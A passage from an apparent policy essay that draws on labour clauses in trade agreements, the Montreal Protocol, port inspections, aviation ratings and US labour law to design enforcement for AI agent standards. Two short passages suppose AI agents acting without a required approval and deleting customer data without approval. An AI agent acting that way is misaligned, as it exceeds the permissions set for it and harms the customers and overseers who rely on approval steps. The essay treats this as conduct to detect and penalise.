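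Censure can also gain force when a more powerful body adopts the ILO's findings. Menashe reports that the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on ILO standards in *Demir v. Turkey* (2008), when it recognised collective bargaining as a right under the European human rights convention. The court held that such standards could count even if the country concerned had not ratified them. Companies' codes of conduct and trade agreements increasingly refer to ILO standards too. Menashe's evidence is mostly legal texts and court decisions, which show that the standards have spread but not whether workers are better off. Outsiders may also enforce the standards selectively, as when a government uses them against a rival but overlooks the same violations by an ally. That would do little to convince other countries that everyone is following the same rules.

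An AI equivalent would need regular reports, reviewers from several sides and a right of complaint. Companies could report how often their agents acted without a required approval and how many customers had turned the approval step off. These reports would have to come every few months, because a three-year cycle would miss whole generations of models. The reviewers could include customers, AI companies' staff, rival developers and independent engineers, so that no company could choose all its own reviewers. The right of complaint is probably the most valuable part, and it should cover companies that never signed up, just as the ILO's union complaints cover countries that never ratified the relevant conventions. The White House Accord, another pledge without penalties, has no comparable right of complaint.

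## Do labour clauses in trade agreements change what happens at work?

The ILO can criticise a government but cannot raise tariffs. A large importing country can use a trade-linked clause to make lower tariffs or larger quotas depend on how its partner treats workers. The United States and the European Union have tried several ways of doing this.

| Design | Example | Who can start a case | What they must prove | Who can lose money | Time taken |
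|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dispute between governments, with proof of a trade effect** | US against Guatemala | A government, though unions can ask it to | A repeated failure to enforce labour law that affected trade | The accused government | Nine years |
| **Dispute between governments, without penalties** | EU against South Korea | A government | A breach of the labour commitments | Nobody | About two years |
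| **Penalties on single workplaces** | US cases in Mexico | Anyone can petition the US government, which decides | That one workplace denied its workers' union rights | That employer and its importers | Often months, but 21 months for one case that went to a panel |
| **Extra or withdrawn trade benefits** | Cambodia and Bangladesh | The importing government | Only what its own scheme requires | Exporters across the country | From yearly decisions to six years |

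### Guatemala: violations without a trade effect

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its own labour laws. They filed the complaint under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. Only a government could take the case to arbitration, and the US government acted slowly. The International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights* describes a long pause while the two governments negotiated an enforcement plan, which they signed in April 2013. The United States restarted the case in September 2014, after Guatemala failed to carry out key parts of the plan. The arbitration panel ruled on 14 June 2017.

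The United States lost its case against Guatemala. The trade agreement prohibited a failure to enforce labour law only if the failure was sustained or recurring and also affected trade between the members. The United States proved that Guatemala had failed to make employers at eight worksites obey court orders covering 74 workers, but the panel concluded that it had not proved a course of inaction "in a manner affecting trade" (*The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report*, 2017).

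The panel decided that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in that trade. The United States therefore didn't have to show that prices or exports had changed, but it did have to show that each employer traded with other members or competed with their goods, and gained an advantage from the failure. It showed this for only one employer, the clothing company Avandia, which was not enough to establish a recurring course of action or inaction.

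A hypothetical exporter shows why this is so hard to prove. The company has 1,000 workers, and wages make up 20% of its costs. It illegally dismisses ten union organisers and ignores a court order to pay them a year's wages. The unpaid wages are 1% of its payroll, or 0.2% of its costs, which is a small competitive advantage at most. The company gains more if the other 990 workers then give up on forming a union. If the union would have won an 8% raise, the company saves 1.6% of its costs. But nobody can document that saving, because the workers never had a chance to negotiate the raise.

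Even a win might have achieved little. The agreement capped the fine at about $15 million a year, less than half a percent of Guatemala's yearly exports to the United States. The money would have gone into a fund for improving labour conditions in Guatemala, and the employers who had ignored the courts would have paid nothing directly.

American negotiators then loosened both conditions in their next agreement with Mexico and Canada. Gramajo, in *Influence on the new USMCA Free Trade Agreement of the arbitral award*, notes that the accused country now has to prove that a violation did not affect trade. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives adds that violations of the rights themselves no longer have to be sustained or recurring.

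### South Korea: a ruling without a penalty

The EU's trade agreement with South Korea, which has applied since 2011, has no penalty for breaking its labour commitments. A panel of experts can only issue a report, which the two sides then discuss. The EU asked for consultations in December 2018, and the panel reported in January 2021.

The panel rejected Korea's argument that its commitments covered only labour matters connected with trade, so the EU didn't have to prove any effect on exports. It found that Korean law wrongly excluded self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people from unions, and wrongly restricted who could become a union official. Korea had also promised "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions, and the panel found that its efforts, though slow, met that commitment.

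In April 2021, Korea ratified three conventions anyway, covering the freedom to form unions, collective bargaining and forced labour. *Enforcing Workers’ Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law* (Bueno and Landau, 2026) lists all three among the ten fundamental conventions. Parliament had already amended the union law in December 2020, while the panel was still at work.

The timing suggests that the EU's case helped, but the government was already fairly willing to ratify. President Moon Jae-in had promised ratification in the 2017 election campaign, and the case gave his government another argument to use in parliament. As in the ILO studies, the law improved more clearly than the practice. In November 2022, seven months after the conventions took effect, a later government that was less sympathetic to unions ordered striking truck drivers back to work. Many of the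 drivers were self-employed, like some of the workers in the EU's complaint.

### Mexico: penalties on one workplace at a time

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) took effect in July 2020. Brookings' *The track record of the USMCA Rapid Response Mechanism* (2024) recounts that congressional Democrats had insisted on adding a new enforcement tool, the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism. The mechanism covers only the rights to form unions and bargain collectively, and it targets individual workplaces rather than governments.

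Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) sets out most of the procedure:

1. Anyone can petition a committee of US officials, which has 30 days to decide whether there is credible evidence of a violation.
2. The United States asks Mexico to investigate. Mexico has 10 days to agree to this, and must finish within 45 days of the request.
3. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments consult for 10 days and try to agree on a remedy.
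4. If they can't agree, the United States can ask for a panel of independent experts, who may inspect the workplace.
5. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can remove the workplace's tariff preferences or impose penalties on its goods. It can block the goods entirely only after repeated violations.

The employer can feel some pressure as early as the second step, when the United States usually suspends "liquidation", the final calculation of customs duties, for goods from that factory. The goods can still enter the country, as IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026) explains, but importers don't know how much duty they will owe.

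If a factory ships $10 million of parts a month and the agreement saves its importers a 2.5% duty, a 45-day investigation would put $375,000 in duties in doubt. The amount could now be much larger, because in July 2026 the United States imposed a further 10% tariff on Mexican goods that don't qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA. If that tariff also applied to goods from a factory that lost its preferences, the sum would be $1.875 million. Settling can cost less. At the Tridonex auto-parts plant, the employer paid more than $600,000 in back pay to at least 154 dismissed workers, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2024).

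### What the Mexican cases achieved

The United States used the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism twice in 2021 and 13 times in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026) reports that the United States used it for the 54th time on 19 November 2026, against Polygroup, which makes plastic Christmas goods and paddling pools. Six of the 54 uses came within eight weeks that autumn.

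By mid-2025 the governments had concluded 32 cases. The table combines the Brookings assessment with a review by Rethink Trade, a programme of the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group. *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) summarises that review. One case can appear in several rows.

| Outcome | Cases, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| **The employer took back workers it had dismissed for union activity** | Nearly two thirds |
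| **The governments called the case "resolved during review"** | 16 |
| **Workers gained a new union, or a new or revised contract** | 11 |
| **The union that complained gained access to the workplace** | 7 |
| **The employer promised to recognise that union and bargain with it** | 5 |

The best-known success was at a General Motors factory in Silao, where the mechanism helped 6,500 employees get a fair vote on a contract that an older union had negotiated. They then formed an independent union, which won an 8.5% raise. By September 2024 unions had used the mechanism in 19 cases in the car industry and signed eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers. Wages under those contracts rose by an average of 8.5% while prices rose by 5.5%, a real gain of about 3%. Some of that gain might have come anyway, because Mexico was raising its minimum wage quickly in those years.

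USTR estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, less than 1% of Mexico's more than 5 million manufacturing workers. Most of them presumably benefited from a fair vote rather than from money. Total back pay and benefits exceeded $6 million by July 2025, according to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker for companies that trade across the border.

Other employers may also have behaved better because they feared a case. The Brookings assessment suggests that this fear helps explain how an independent union succeeded at a 3M factory without using the mechanism, but finds no sign of such effects in Mexican wages overall. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, said the mechanism "has not actually changed the reality" for Mexico's working class.

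Employers can also respond by leaving. VU Manufacturing, where workers had brought two cases, closed its factory rather than bargain with an independent union. The company was already facing bankruptcy, so the mechanism may not have caused the closure. HR Policy Global, an employers' group, counted two closures in the first 38 cases.

Results have weakened over time. Most cases that began after 2022 had not produced a new union or contract by mid-2025. Newer cases have had less time to do so, and unions may have brought their strongest cases first. But Rethink Trade also found weaknesses in the settlements. Employers often had to publish a promise of neutrality and train their staff, but these measures had no lasting effect at Atento, a call centre where a panel later found a violation. It is also unclear whether a case "resolved during review" counts as a first offence, so an employer might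 settle repeatedly without facing the harshest penalty.

None of this proves how much the mechanism itself changed, because both reviews describe workplaces that had cases without comparing them with similar workplaces that didn't. Rethink Trade found that people filed 56 petitions in the first five years, while the United States opened 37 cases. The reasons for rejecting petitions are secret, which makes a fair comparison harder. Spiegelman (2024), in *Analysts*, quotes two policy analysts who called early praise for the mechanism "premature". The US Department of Labor commissioned an independent evaluation from the research organisation NORC, but it examined 19 aid projects that supported Mexico's labour reforms, not the penalties.

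### How rapid is it?

The petition stage takes 30 days and Mexico's investigation takes 45, for a total of 75. That is very fast compared with Guatemala, but it doesn't include the time needed to fix the problem. At Akwel Juárez, an auto-parts plant, a union petitioned in October 2024 and Mexico found a violation the following January. The governments closed the case in September 2026, 23 months after the petition.

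Cases that go to a panel take even longer. At the Camino Rojo gold and silver mine, the union Los Mineros alleged that the employer had helped a rival union to replace it, and that workers who refused to switch faced threats and violence. Los Mineros petitioned in June 2024, and the panel's ruling came out in March 2026. USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds “Severe” Denial of Rights* (2026) reports that the panel called the mine the "main promoter" of the violation.

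Mexico's government disputed the findings, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group. The mine's owner still agreed to replace the general manager and give Los Mineros access to the mine. The owner's plan made no strong commitment to protect workers who had received death threats, some of whom were still in hiding. Trade penalties can make an employer reinstate workers but can't keep them safe on the way to work.

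Panels don't always agree with the United States. The first panel to hear a case decided in 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over the San Martín mine (Kagan 2024, *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*). The United States won the next two cases, at Atento and Camino Rojo.

The mechanism's rules had not changed by mid-October 2026, but its future has been less certain since the agreement's first joint review that July. The United States declined to renew the agreement, citing its shortcomings and American trade deficits, but the agreement remains in force (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026)). The three countries will now review it every year. Labour was on the agenda of the July talks between the United States and Mexico, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expects the harder labour questions to continue into 2027.

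Many unions want to extend it to cover farms, more labour rights and workplaces in the United States and Canada (Trade Justice Network, *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections*, 2026). At present, a case against either country can concern only a workplace already under an enforced order from a national labour board, and every case so far has been in Mexico. Separately, Mexico has required avocado exporters since October 2026 to have a certificate that they meet their labour and social security obligations.

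### Cambodia and Bangladesh: rewards and withdrawals

Before 2005, the United States limited how much clothing it imported from many countries. In a 1999 agreement, it offered to raise Cambodia's quotas by up to 14% a year, and later 18%, if the country's garment factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and international standards. The two governments asked the ILO to inspect the factories, and inspections began in 2001.

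The bonus depended on the whole industry, which could have tempted individual factories to cheat. Suppose 200 factories share a bonus worth 1,000, so each receives 5, and good conditions cost each factory 3. If they all comply, each gains 2. But a factory that violates the standards saves the 3 and still gets its 5, as long as the country doesn't lose the bonus. Cambodia reduced this problem by allowing only factories that accepted ILO inspections to export under the quotas. The ILO also named factories that hadn't fixed their violations by a follow-up visit, so buyers could see which ones were responsible.

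Compliance improved while the bonus existed, and the United States granted larger quotas several times. The bonus ended with the worldwide quota system at the end of 2004. Inspections continued, but the ILO programme stopped naming factories in 2006. Ang, Brown, Dehejia and Robertson (2012) studied the inspection records and found that improvement then slowed, although compliance didn't generally return to its starting level. Factories that supplied brands with a reputation to protect complied better than others.

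The programme began naming factories again in 2014, and in *Lights On* (2020), Robertson found that this improved compliance. Disclosure therefore seems to account for some of the improvement that people might otherwise credit to the quota bonus. It probably worked because foreign buyers read the reports, so a factory whose buyers don't care about compliance would have less to fear from being named.

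The American action against Bangladesh was much weaker than it looked. In June 2013, two months after the Rana Plaza collapse, President Obama suspended the country's benefits under a scheme that lowered American tariffs for poorer countries. The AFL-CIO had asked for this in 2007. But the scheme didn't cover clothing, so the garment factories lost nothing directly. The suspension mainly affected goods such as tents and golf equipment, which made up about $35 million, or 0.7%, of the $4.9 billion that Bangladesh sold to the United States in 2012.

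Bangladesh amended its labour law the following month, and many factories became safer over the next few years. The tariff decision may have added to the embarrassment, but clothing brands and unions had also signed a legally binding agreement to inspect factories and pay for repairs. A brand could stop buying from a factory that refused, which threatened the factory's owner far more directly than a tariff on tents made by other companies.

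The EU's withdrawal of trade benefits from Cambodia in August 2020 had more economic force. It covered about a fifth of the country's exports to the EU, including some clothing and shoes, and followed an 18-month procedure. The EU objected to violations of union rights and to repression of the political opposition. During the procedure, Cambodia amended its union law and prosecutors dropped some charges against union leaders. But the government did not restore the main opposition party, which its courts had dissolved in 2017, and in 2022 it jailed the leader of a casino strike. Trade pressure, like the ILO's critical reports, achieved least where concessions might have threatened the government's hold on power.

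### What larger comparisons find

*Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) compared trade agreements that make benefits depend on human rights with agreements that only encourage countries to respect them. The binding agreements were associated with less repression, and the others made no clear difference. This supports attaching a penalty, but the study measured abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, which a government could stop while still letting factories dismiss union members.

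Comparing labour rights just before and after a trade agreement is signed can miss improvements made during negotiations. Kim (2012), in *Ex Ante Due Diligence*, found that countries tended to improve labour rights before signing a trade agreement with the United States, while they were trying to win its approval. Suppose a country's labour score rises from 10 to 14 during negotiations and then stays there. A researcher who compares the years just before and after signing will find no effect, even if the prospect of an agreement caused the whole increase.

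Mexico fits Kim's pattern well. It reformed its constitution in 2017 and its labour law in 2019, before the USMCA took effect. The new law gave workers secret votes on their unions and contracts, and Mexico created new labour courts. These reforms apply to millions of people, far more than work at the sites in the 54 cases. Mexican unions had wanted such changes for decades, and a 2009 complaint to the ILO had added pressure, so the trade negotiations were only part of the cause. The later cases helped stop employers and established unions from undermining the new votes.

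Improvements can also follow an agreement. Dewan and Ronconi (2018) found that Latin American countries that signed trade agreements with the United States increased their number of labour inspectors by about 20% and their inspections by almost 60%. Increased inspection is a more direct sign of change at work than a new law, but it doesn't guarantee better conditions. Guatemala still failed to enforce court orders under CAFTA-DR, one of these agreements.

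In *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (2023), Abman, Lundberg, McLaren and Ruta found that trade agreements without a ban on child labour reduced children's employment and increased school enrolment, while agreements with a ban had the opposite effect. One explanation is that a ban lowers what children can earn, so a poor family may send more of them to work to make up the loss. Union rights don't create this problem in the same way, but the result shows that a clause can hurt the people it is supposed to protect even if governments take it seriously.

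### Are these clauses protectionism in disguise?

Many developing countries suspect that rich ones use labour standards as an excuse to keep out cheap goods. In 1996 the members of the World Trade Organization jointly rejected "the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes". Low wages are often a poor country's main advantage in trade, and a clause that removed this advantage could leave workers without jobs.

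The older cases give this objection little support. Guatemala and South Korea faced no new trade barriers. Cambodia's bonus let more foreign clothing into the United States, although it was valuable only because the United States already restricted clothing imports. Protectionism is easier to see in Bangladesh's case, but it weakened the penalty there. The American tariff scheme excluded most clothing to shield domestic producers, so the United States had few benefits to withdraw from the garment industry.

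Mexico is a harder case because the US government openly describes the mechanism as help for American workers. When it acted against a Yokohama tyre factory in September 2026, it mentioned that the company had recently closed a Virginia plant that had employed nearly 600 people. About half of the cases concern the car industry, where American and Mexican factories compete closely.

The motive in these cases seems mixed, but the remedies mostly go to Mexican workers. A Mexican union and an international network of labour lawyers filed the Yokohama petition, and they had their own reasons to complain. The United States has also lifted penalties after employers carried out their remedies, ending its suspensions at three factories in August, September and October 2026. The mechanism has worked badly as a way to bring jobs back to the United States, and some American unions criticise it for that.

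American tariffs over forced labour, which took effect in July 2026, deserve more suspicion. They apply rates of 10% or 12.5%, with some exemptions, to imports from 60 economies that the US says have failed to ban goods made with forced labour or to enforce a ban properly. ICPA notes that the tariffs started immediately after a temporary general surcharge on imports expired. The 10% group includes countries that already have a ban, so adopting one may lower a country's rate by only 2.5 percentage points. A tariff designed mainly to change behaviour would offer a larger reward. The threat may still have had some effect, since USTR says 12 more economies had adopted bans by July.

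In *Labor Clauses in Trade Agreements*, Carrère, Olarreaga and Raess (2022) tested more broadly the objection that labour clauses are disguised trade barriers. They found that the clauses did not, on average, reduce trade between the countries that signed them. Exports from low-income countries even increased when the clause included strong provisions for cooperation. These results are good evidence against the objection as a general claim about labour clauses. They are of little help in judging tariffs that one government imposes without an agreement, which are easier to misuse.

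### Which features go with results

Labour clauses have worked better when the people affected could start a case. Mexican unions, like the unions that complain to the ILO, knew which workers an employer had dismissed and why. But they still depended on the US government to take up their petitions, and it can ignore a violation for political reasons. Publishing every petition and the reasons for each rejection would make violations harder to ignore.

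Requiring proof of a trade effect is a poor safeguard against protectionism, because the case then depends on competition between companies rather than on what happened to the workers. It is better to limit the penalty to the employer responsible and lift it once the problem is fixed. Under the Mexican mechanism, the employer can usually end the uncertainty over duties by settling, whereas Guatemala lost nothing by letting its case drag on. The remedy also has to be concrete, because reinstating a union organiser changes more than another training session does.

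South Korea shows that a clause without penalties can still help when the government already leans towards reform. Mexico's government was also changing the law, and the country had support from American aid projects. Crediting the penalties alone for Mexico's results would therefore be a mistake, as would expecting the same results from a government determined to keep independent unions out.

A trade-linked clause for AI agents could let customers or employees complain that a particular seller's agent deletes data without approval. Only that seller would then risk losing access to the market, whereas the other proposal would bar AI products from whole countries. Complainants shouldn't have to prove that the seller won business by dropping the approval step. In the example with two sellers, they would have to prove the 20 in extra business, which is even harder to observe than the missing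 approval. The early pressure would also need a different form, because governments don't charge customs duty on an agent that runs on a foreign server. A government could, for instance, take a deposit from the seller during the investigation and return it once the approval step works.

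## When common standards have held, and when they have not

Labour clauses in trade agreements usually bind two or three governments at a time. A minimum standard for AI agents would have to hold across a whole market, including against sellers and governments that never wanted it. Four older standards, covering the ozone layer, ships' crews, airlines and American workers, have mostly done this. A global minimum tax has weakened since governments agreed on it, and rules on autonomous weapons have yet to take shape. In each case it helps to ask what a defector (a country or company that breaks or avoids the standard) stood to gain, how others could detect a breach, what an outsider lost, and who paid for compliance.

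### Ozone: no trade with outsiders

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap chemicals, in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam. Scientists then found that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. As the OECD noted in 1997, CFC emissions do the same damage wherever they occur. A country that gave up CFCs alone would therefore bear the whole cost and get only part of the benefit.

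The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. If it had restricted only members' own factories, production could have moved elsewhere. To prevent this, UNEP's *Article 4* required each member to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-members within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and from 1993 it barred developing members from exporting them to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the substances and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members.

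A non-member could escape these limits by following the Protocol's controls and supplying data to prove it. Brack, who studied the Protocol's trade rules, found that negotiators later disagreed about whether the rules were mainly meant to persuade more countries to join or to stop industry from moving.

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits, like the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose for AI, put more pressure on countries outside it as membership grows. Suppose a country saves 6 by staying outside but would lose 10 in trade if every other country joined, and its loss rises in proportion to the share of world trade inside the Protocol. Once that share passes 60%, the country does better to join, which raises the cost of staying out for the next one. The Protocol had 163 members by 1997, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

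The threat of trade restrictions probably wasn't enough to bring countries with large home markets into the Montreal Protocol. China and India stayed out at first. Poorer countries had done little of the damage to the ozone layer, and the Protocol gave them about ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also set up a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

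Cheating also became less profitable as substitutes appeared. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and a company with replacements to sell has little reason to defend the old product. Even so, smugglers found buyers in the 1990s because equipment built for CFCs still needed them.

The best-known breach came later and involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010, but emissions began to rise again in 2013. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that stations in South Korea and on a Japanese island recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and that the spikes grew after 2012. Stations on other continents recorded nothing similar. Scientists traced the pollution to eastern China, where emissions had risen by about 7,000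 metric tons a year, or 40 to 60% of the estimated global increase.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories. By 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tons a year, below the 7,200 tons a year before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals*. The Protocol's trade limits played no direct part, since China was a member. The Chinese government had accepted money from the fund to convert the country's foam industry, and public measurements made the problem hard to deny.

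It is a success, but the monitoring had large gaps. The study that located the rise came about six years after the rise began. Scientists could locate it only because two stations happened to be downwind, and The Conversation (2019) warned of gaps in the monitoring network elsewhere. The measurements also detect only gas that has escaped, so they miss most of the gas still locked in new foam, which will leak out over decades.

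### Ships: inspection in port

The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 covers seafarers' contracts, pay, rest and medical care. A port can stop a ship that breaches the convention from leaving, whereas the ILO can only criticise a government that ignores its conventions on unions.

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country's labour rules then apply on board. A country can therefore earn registration fees by asking little of owners. If the convention bound only the ships of countries that had ratified it, an owner could avoid it by re-registering the ship in a country that had not.

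Ports prevent this by applying the standard to every visiting ship, apart from exceptions such as fishing boats and warships. Under the Paris MoU, European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections. Its *Guidelines on ILO MLC2006* (2025) tell inspectors to treat ships from non-ratifying countries no more favourably than others, and to inspect them in more detail. For instance, an American container ship that calls at Rotterdam must meet the convention even though the United States hasn't ratified it.

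Some invented numbers show how good the inspectors have to be. An owner underpays a crew of 20 by $100 a month each, which saves $24,000 a year. Inspectors visit once a year. If they notice, the owner must pay the crew what it owes before the ship can sail, and loses five days' earnings at $15,000 a day, or $75,000. With *p* as the chance that inspectors notice, underpaying stops being worthwhile when:

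*p* × 75,000 > (1 − *p*) × 24,000, or *p* > 24%

Catching one cheat in four is enough here, because a delay costs so much more than the owner saves on wages.

Nobody knows how likely inspectors are to catch a violation. In a campaign focused on wages and contracts, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships (0.78%) for faults in those areas, and Paris MoU (2025) concluded that compliance was good. That may be right, but shallow inspections would also produce a low detention rate, and the authorities publish the questions for such campaigns in advance, so owners can get their paperwork in order.

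The figures for all causes are higher. Paris MoU (2026) reports that its members detained 4.18% of the ships they inspected in 2025, up from 4.03% the year before, and banned 19 ships from their ports. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance* gives the totals as 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections. Most of the leading faults concerned the ship itself, such as fire safety, but breaches of health and social protection rules were the third most common, at 10% of the total.

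Australia publishes separate figures for labour. In 2025 its maritime safety agency, AMSA, found 1,185 breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention and detained 12 ships for serious ones. It also received 169 complaints, 102 of them directly from seafarers. Seafarers see problems during the year that a port inspector may miss in a few hours on board, but they may worry that complaining will make it harder to get their next job.

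Inspectors are weakest on abuses that leave no trace in port. Crew members can falsify their rest records, for example. ETF's *20 years of the Maritime Labour Convention*, from Europe's transport unions, asks for better training so that inspectors can examine working hours and unpaid wages more closely. Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, blames loose wording that inspectors interpret differently. Some recruiters illegally charge seafarers for a job, according to IHRB's *Will new amendments to the 2025 Maritime Labour Convention advance seafarer rights?* (2025), and this happens ashore, before the seafarer boards. Maritime Professional reports that a growing number of ships sail with fraudulent registrations and certificates.

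Shipowners pay for compliance, but they can pass much of the cost on to customers because their rivals use the same ports. The governments that run the ports pay the inspectors.

### Aviation: rating the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether the government of each foreign airline flying to the United States supervises it properly, rather than inspecting every airline itself (FAA, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, 2024). It publishes a rating for each country it assesses: Category 1 if the country's regulator meets the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and Category 2 if it doesn't. Trager and colleagues propose certifying governments for AI in much the same way.

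Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing services to the United States but can't start new ones, as the FAA (2022) noted when it downgraded Russia. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rica's airlines were in this position after their country lost the top rating it had held since 1996. The penalty applies to every airline in the country, which is unfair to the safe ones but gives them a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

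A government gains little by failing to supervise its airlines properly. It saves some inspectors' salaries, and its airlines may save on maintenance, but crashes are terrible for an airline's business with or without a rating. The government and its airlines pay for proper supervision, and the United States pays for the assessments.

The rating seems to work best on countries that want more flights. India regained its Category 1 rating in 2015, after about 14 months. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023, after 28 months and an amendment to its aviation law. Thailand took more than nine years. Thai Airways had ended its last American route shortly before the downgrade, so the country had less to lose. Russia had nothing to lose when the FAA lowered its rating in April 2022, because the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft.

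Three or four countries don't establish a pattern, and Thailand may have had more to fix. The FAA calls the programme "proven" in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, but flying has become safer almost everywhere, partly because aircraft have improved. The programme also has a narrow reach. Since 2013 the FAA has dropped countries from the list if they have had no air service to the United States for four years and little contact with the agency, according to an FAA notice on the programme's history.

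### American workers: one law for one market

In the early twentieth century, American states set their own rules on child labour, so a state that banned it could lose business to factories in states that didn't. Congress tried to address this in 1916 by barring interstate trade in goods from factories that had recently employed children under 14, or had worked children under 16 at night or for more than eight hours a day.

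Defending this law before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), the government argued that states had repealed good laws, and postponed others "time and again", because legislators feared competition from other states. It admitted that child labour might not be cheaper, but said manufacturers believed it was and told legislators so, which was enough to deter them. This is one side's legal argument, not a count of repealed laws, but it describes a regulatory chill quite precisely.

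The government also explained that even if a state could keep out goods made by children, its factories would still have to compete with those goods in other states and in export markets. If a mill sold 20% of its cloth in its own state and the rest elsewhere, a ban would protect only that 20%.

The Court struck the law down by one vote, holding that Congress couldn't use its power over trade to equalise working conditions between states. Congress passed another child labour law soon afterwards, and the Court rejected that too (DocsTeach, *Fair Labor Standards Act*).

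President Franklin Roosevelt tried to set labor standards through a pledge in 1933. Employers signed 2.3 million agreements covering 16.3 million workers, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*. They promised a working week of 35 to 40 hours, a minimum wage of $12 to $15 a week and, with some exceptions, no workers under 16. In return they could display a blue eagle, and patriotic customers were supposed to buy only from them. Industries also adopted more detailed codes, which had legal force.

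In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes. That year about 40% of government contractors, employing 1.5 million workers, cut wages below the codes' standards and lengthened hours beyond them. This is good evidence that many employers wouldn't keep a standard voluntarily, though contractors were under unusual pressure because the government had to give each contract to the lowest bidder. The other 60% apparently hadn't yet done the same.

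The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 finally set one minimum for the national market. It banned "oppressive child labor," set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, and limited the normal working week to 44 hours. Roosevelt's side had wanted 40 cents and 40 hours. Members of Congress proposed 72 amendments, nearly all to weaken the bill, and Southern members won a lower starting wage. The final version covered industries that employed only about a fifth of the country's workers.

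The Act required employers to keep records of wages and hours, and barred them from shipping goods to other states if they had broken the rules in making them. Deliberate violations carried a fine of up to $10,000, with up to six months in prison for repeat offenders. A Georgia lumber producer challenged the Act, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *United States v. Darby* (1941). The government again argued that "no State, acting alone" could set much higher standards than its competitors. This time the Court agreed that Congress could act, and overruled *Hammer*.

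Lumber companies then found ways around the law. Seltzer's thesis, *Causes and consequences of American minimum wage legislation, 1911-1947*, documents that some sold only within their own state, which was legal, and others paid less than the minimum. Makers of seamless stockings mostly complied, and replaced workers with machines.

Much of the burden fell on the South, where wages were lowest. Wu (2025), in *Assault on the Low-Wage Economy*, finds substantial job losses in manufacturing. Seltzer (1997), in *The Effects of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, finds that Southern lumber companies employed fewer workers relative to companies elsewhere, but that wartime orders and changes in timber supply kept total employment from falling. Revesz's worry about national standards applies here, since the minimum eliminated some low-wage jobs along with low-wage competition.

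The law only partly explains the decline of child labour. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with jobs had already fallen from about 18% in 1900 to 5% in 1930. Illegal child labour also persists. Inspectors found 1,012 minors working illegally in the 2015 fiscal year and 5,792 in 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Child Labor*. Some of the rise could reflect better detection, but the department's auditor found that it lacked the resources to investigate and punish violations properly in those years, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOL Child Labor Work Strained as Violations Rose, Report Says* (2025).

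Fines are now fairly large. In the 2025 fiscal year the department imposed $37.2 million in cases involving more than 5,200 minors, or roughly $7,000 for each child the inspectors found, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. But an employer who expects inspectors to find one in ten of the children it employs faces an expected fine of about $700 a child, which may well be less than it saves by employing them.

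### The global minimum tax: a clever rule and a powerful exception

Countries compete for companies by lowering taxes, much as they might by lowering safety standards. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. Unlike most common standards, this minimum can still apply to profits earned in a country that refuses to adopt it.

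Suppose a company earns 100 in a tax haven that charges 5%. Before the agreement, it paid 5 in tax. Under the new rules, the company's home country can collect another 10, bringing the total to 15. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The real calculation exempts some profit, based on local staff and equipment. On the rest, a rate below 15% no longer saves the company money, so the haven can't use one to attract companies.

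The haven also loses revenue by defecting. If it doesn't raise its own tax on the company to 15%, another government collects the extra 10. Many low-tax countries therefore raised their own taxes. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinationals in 2025. Breaches are easy to see because tax laws are public and companies have to report what they pay in each country.

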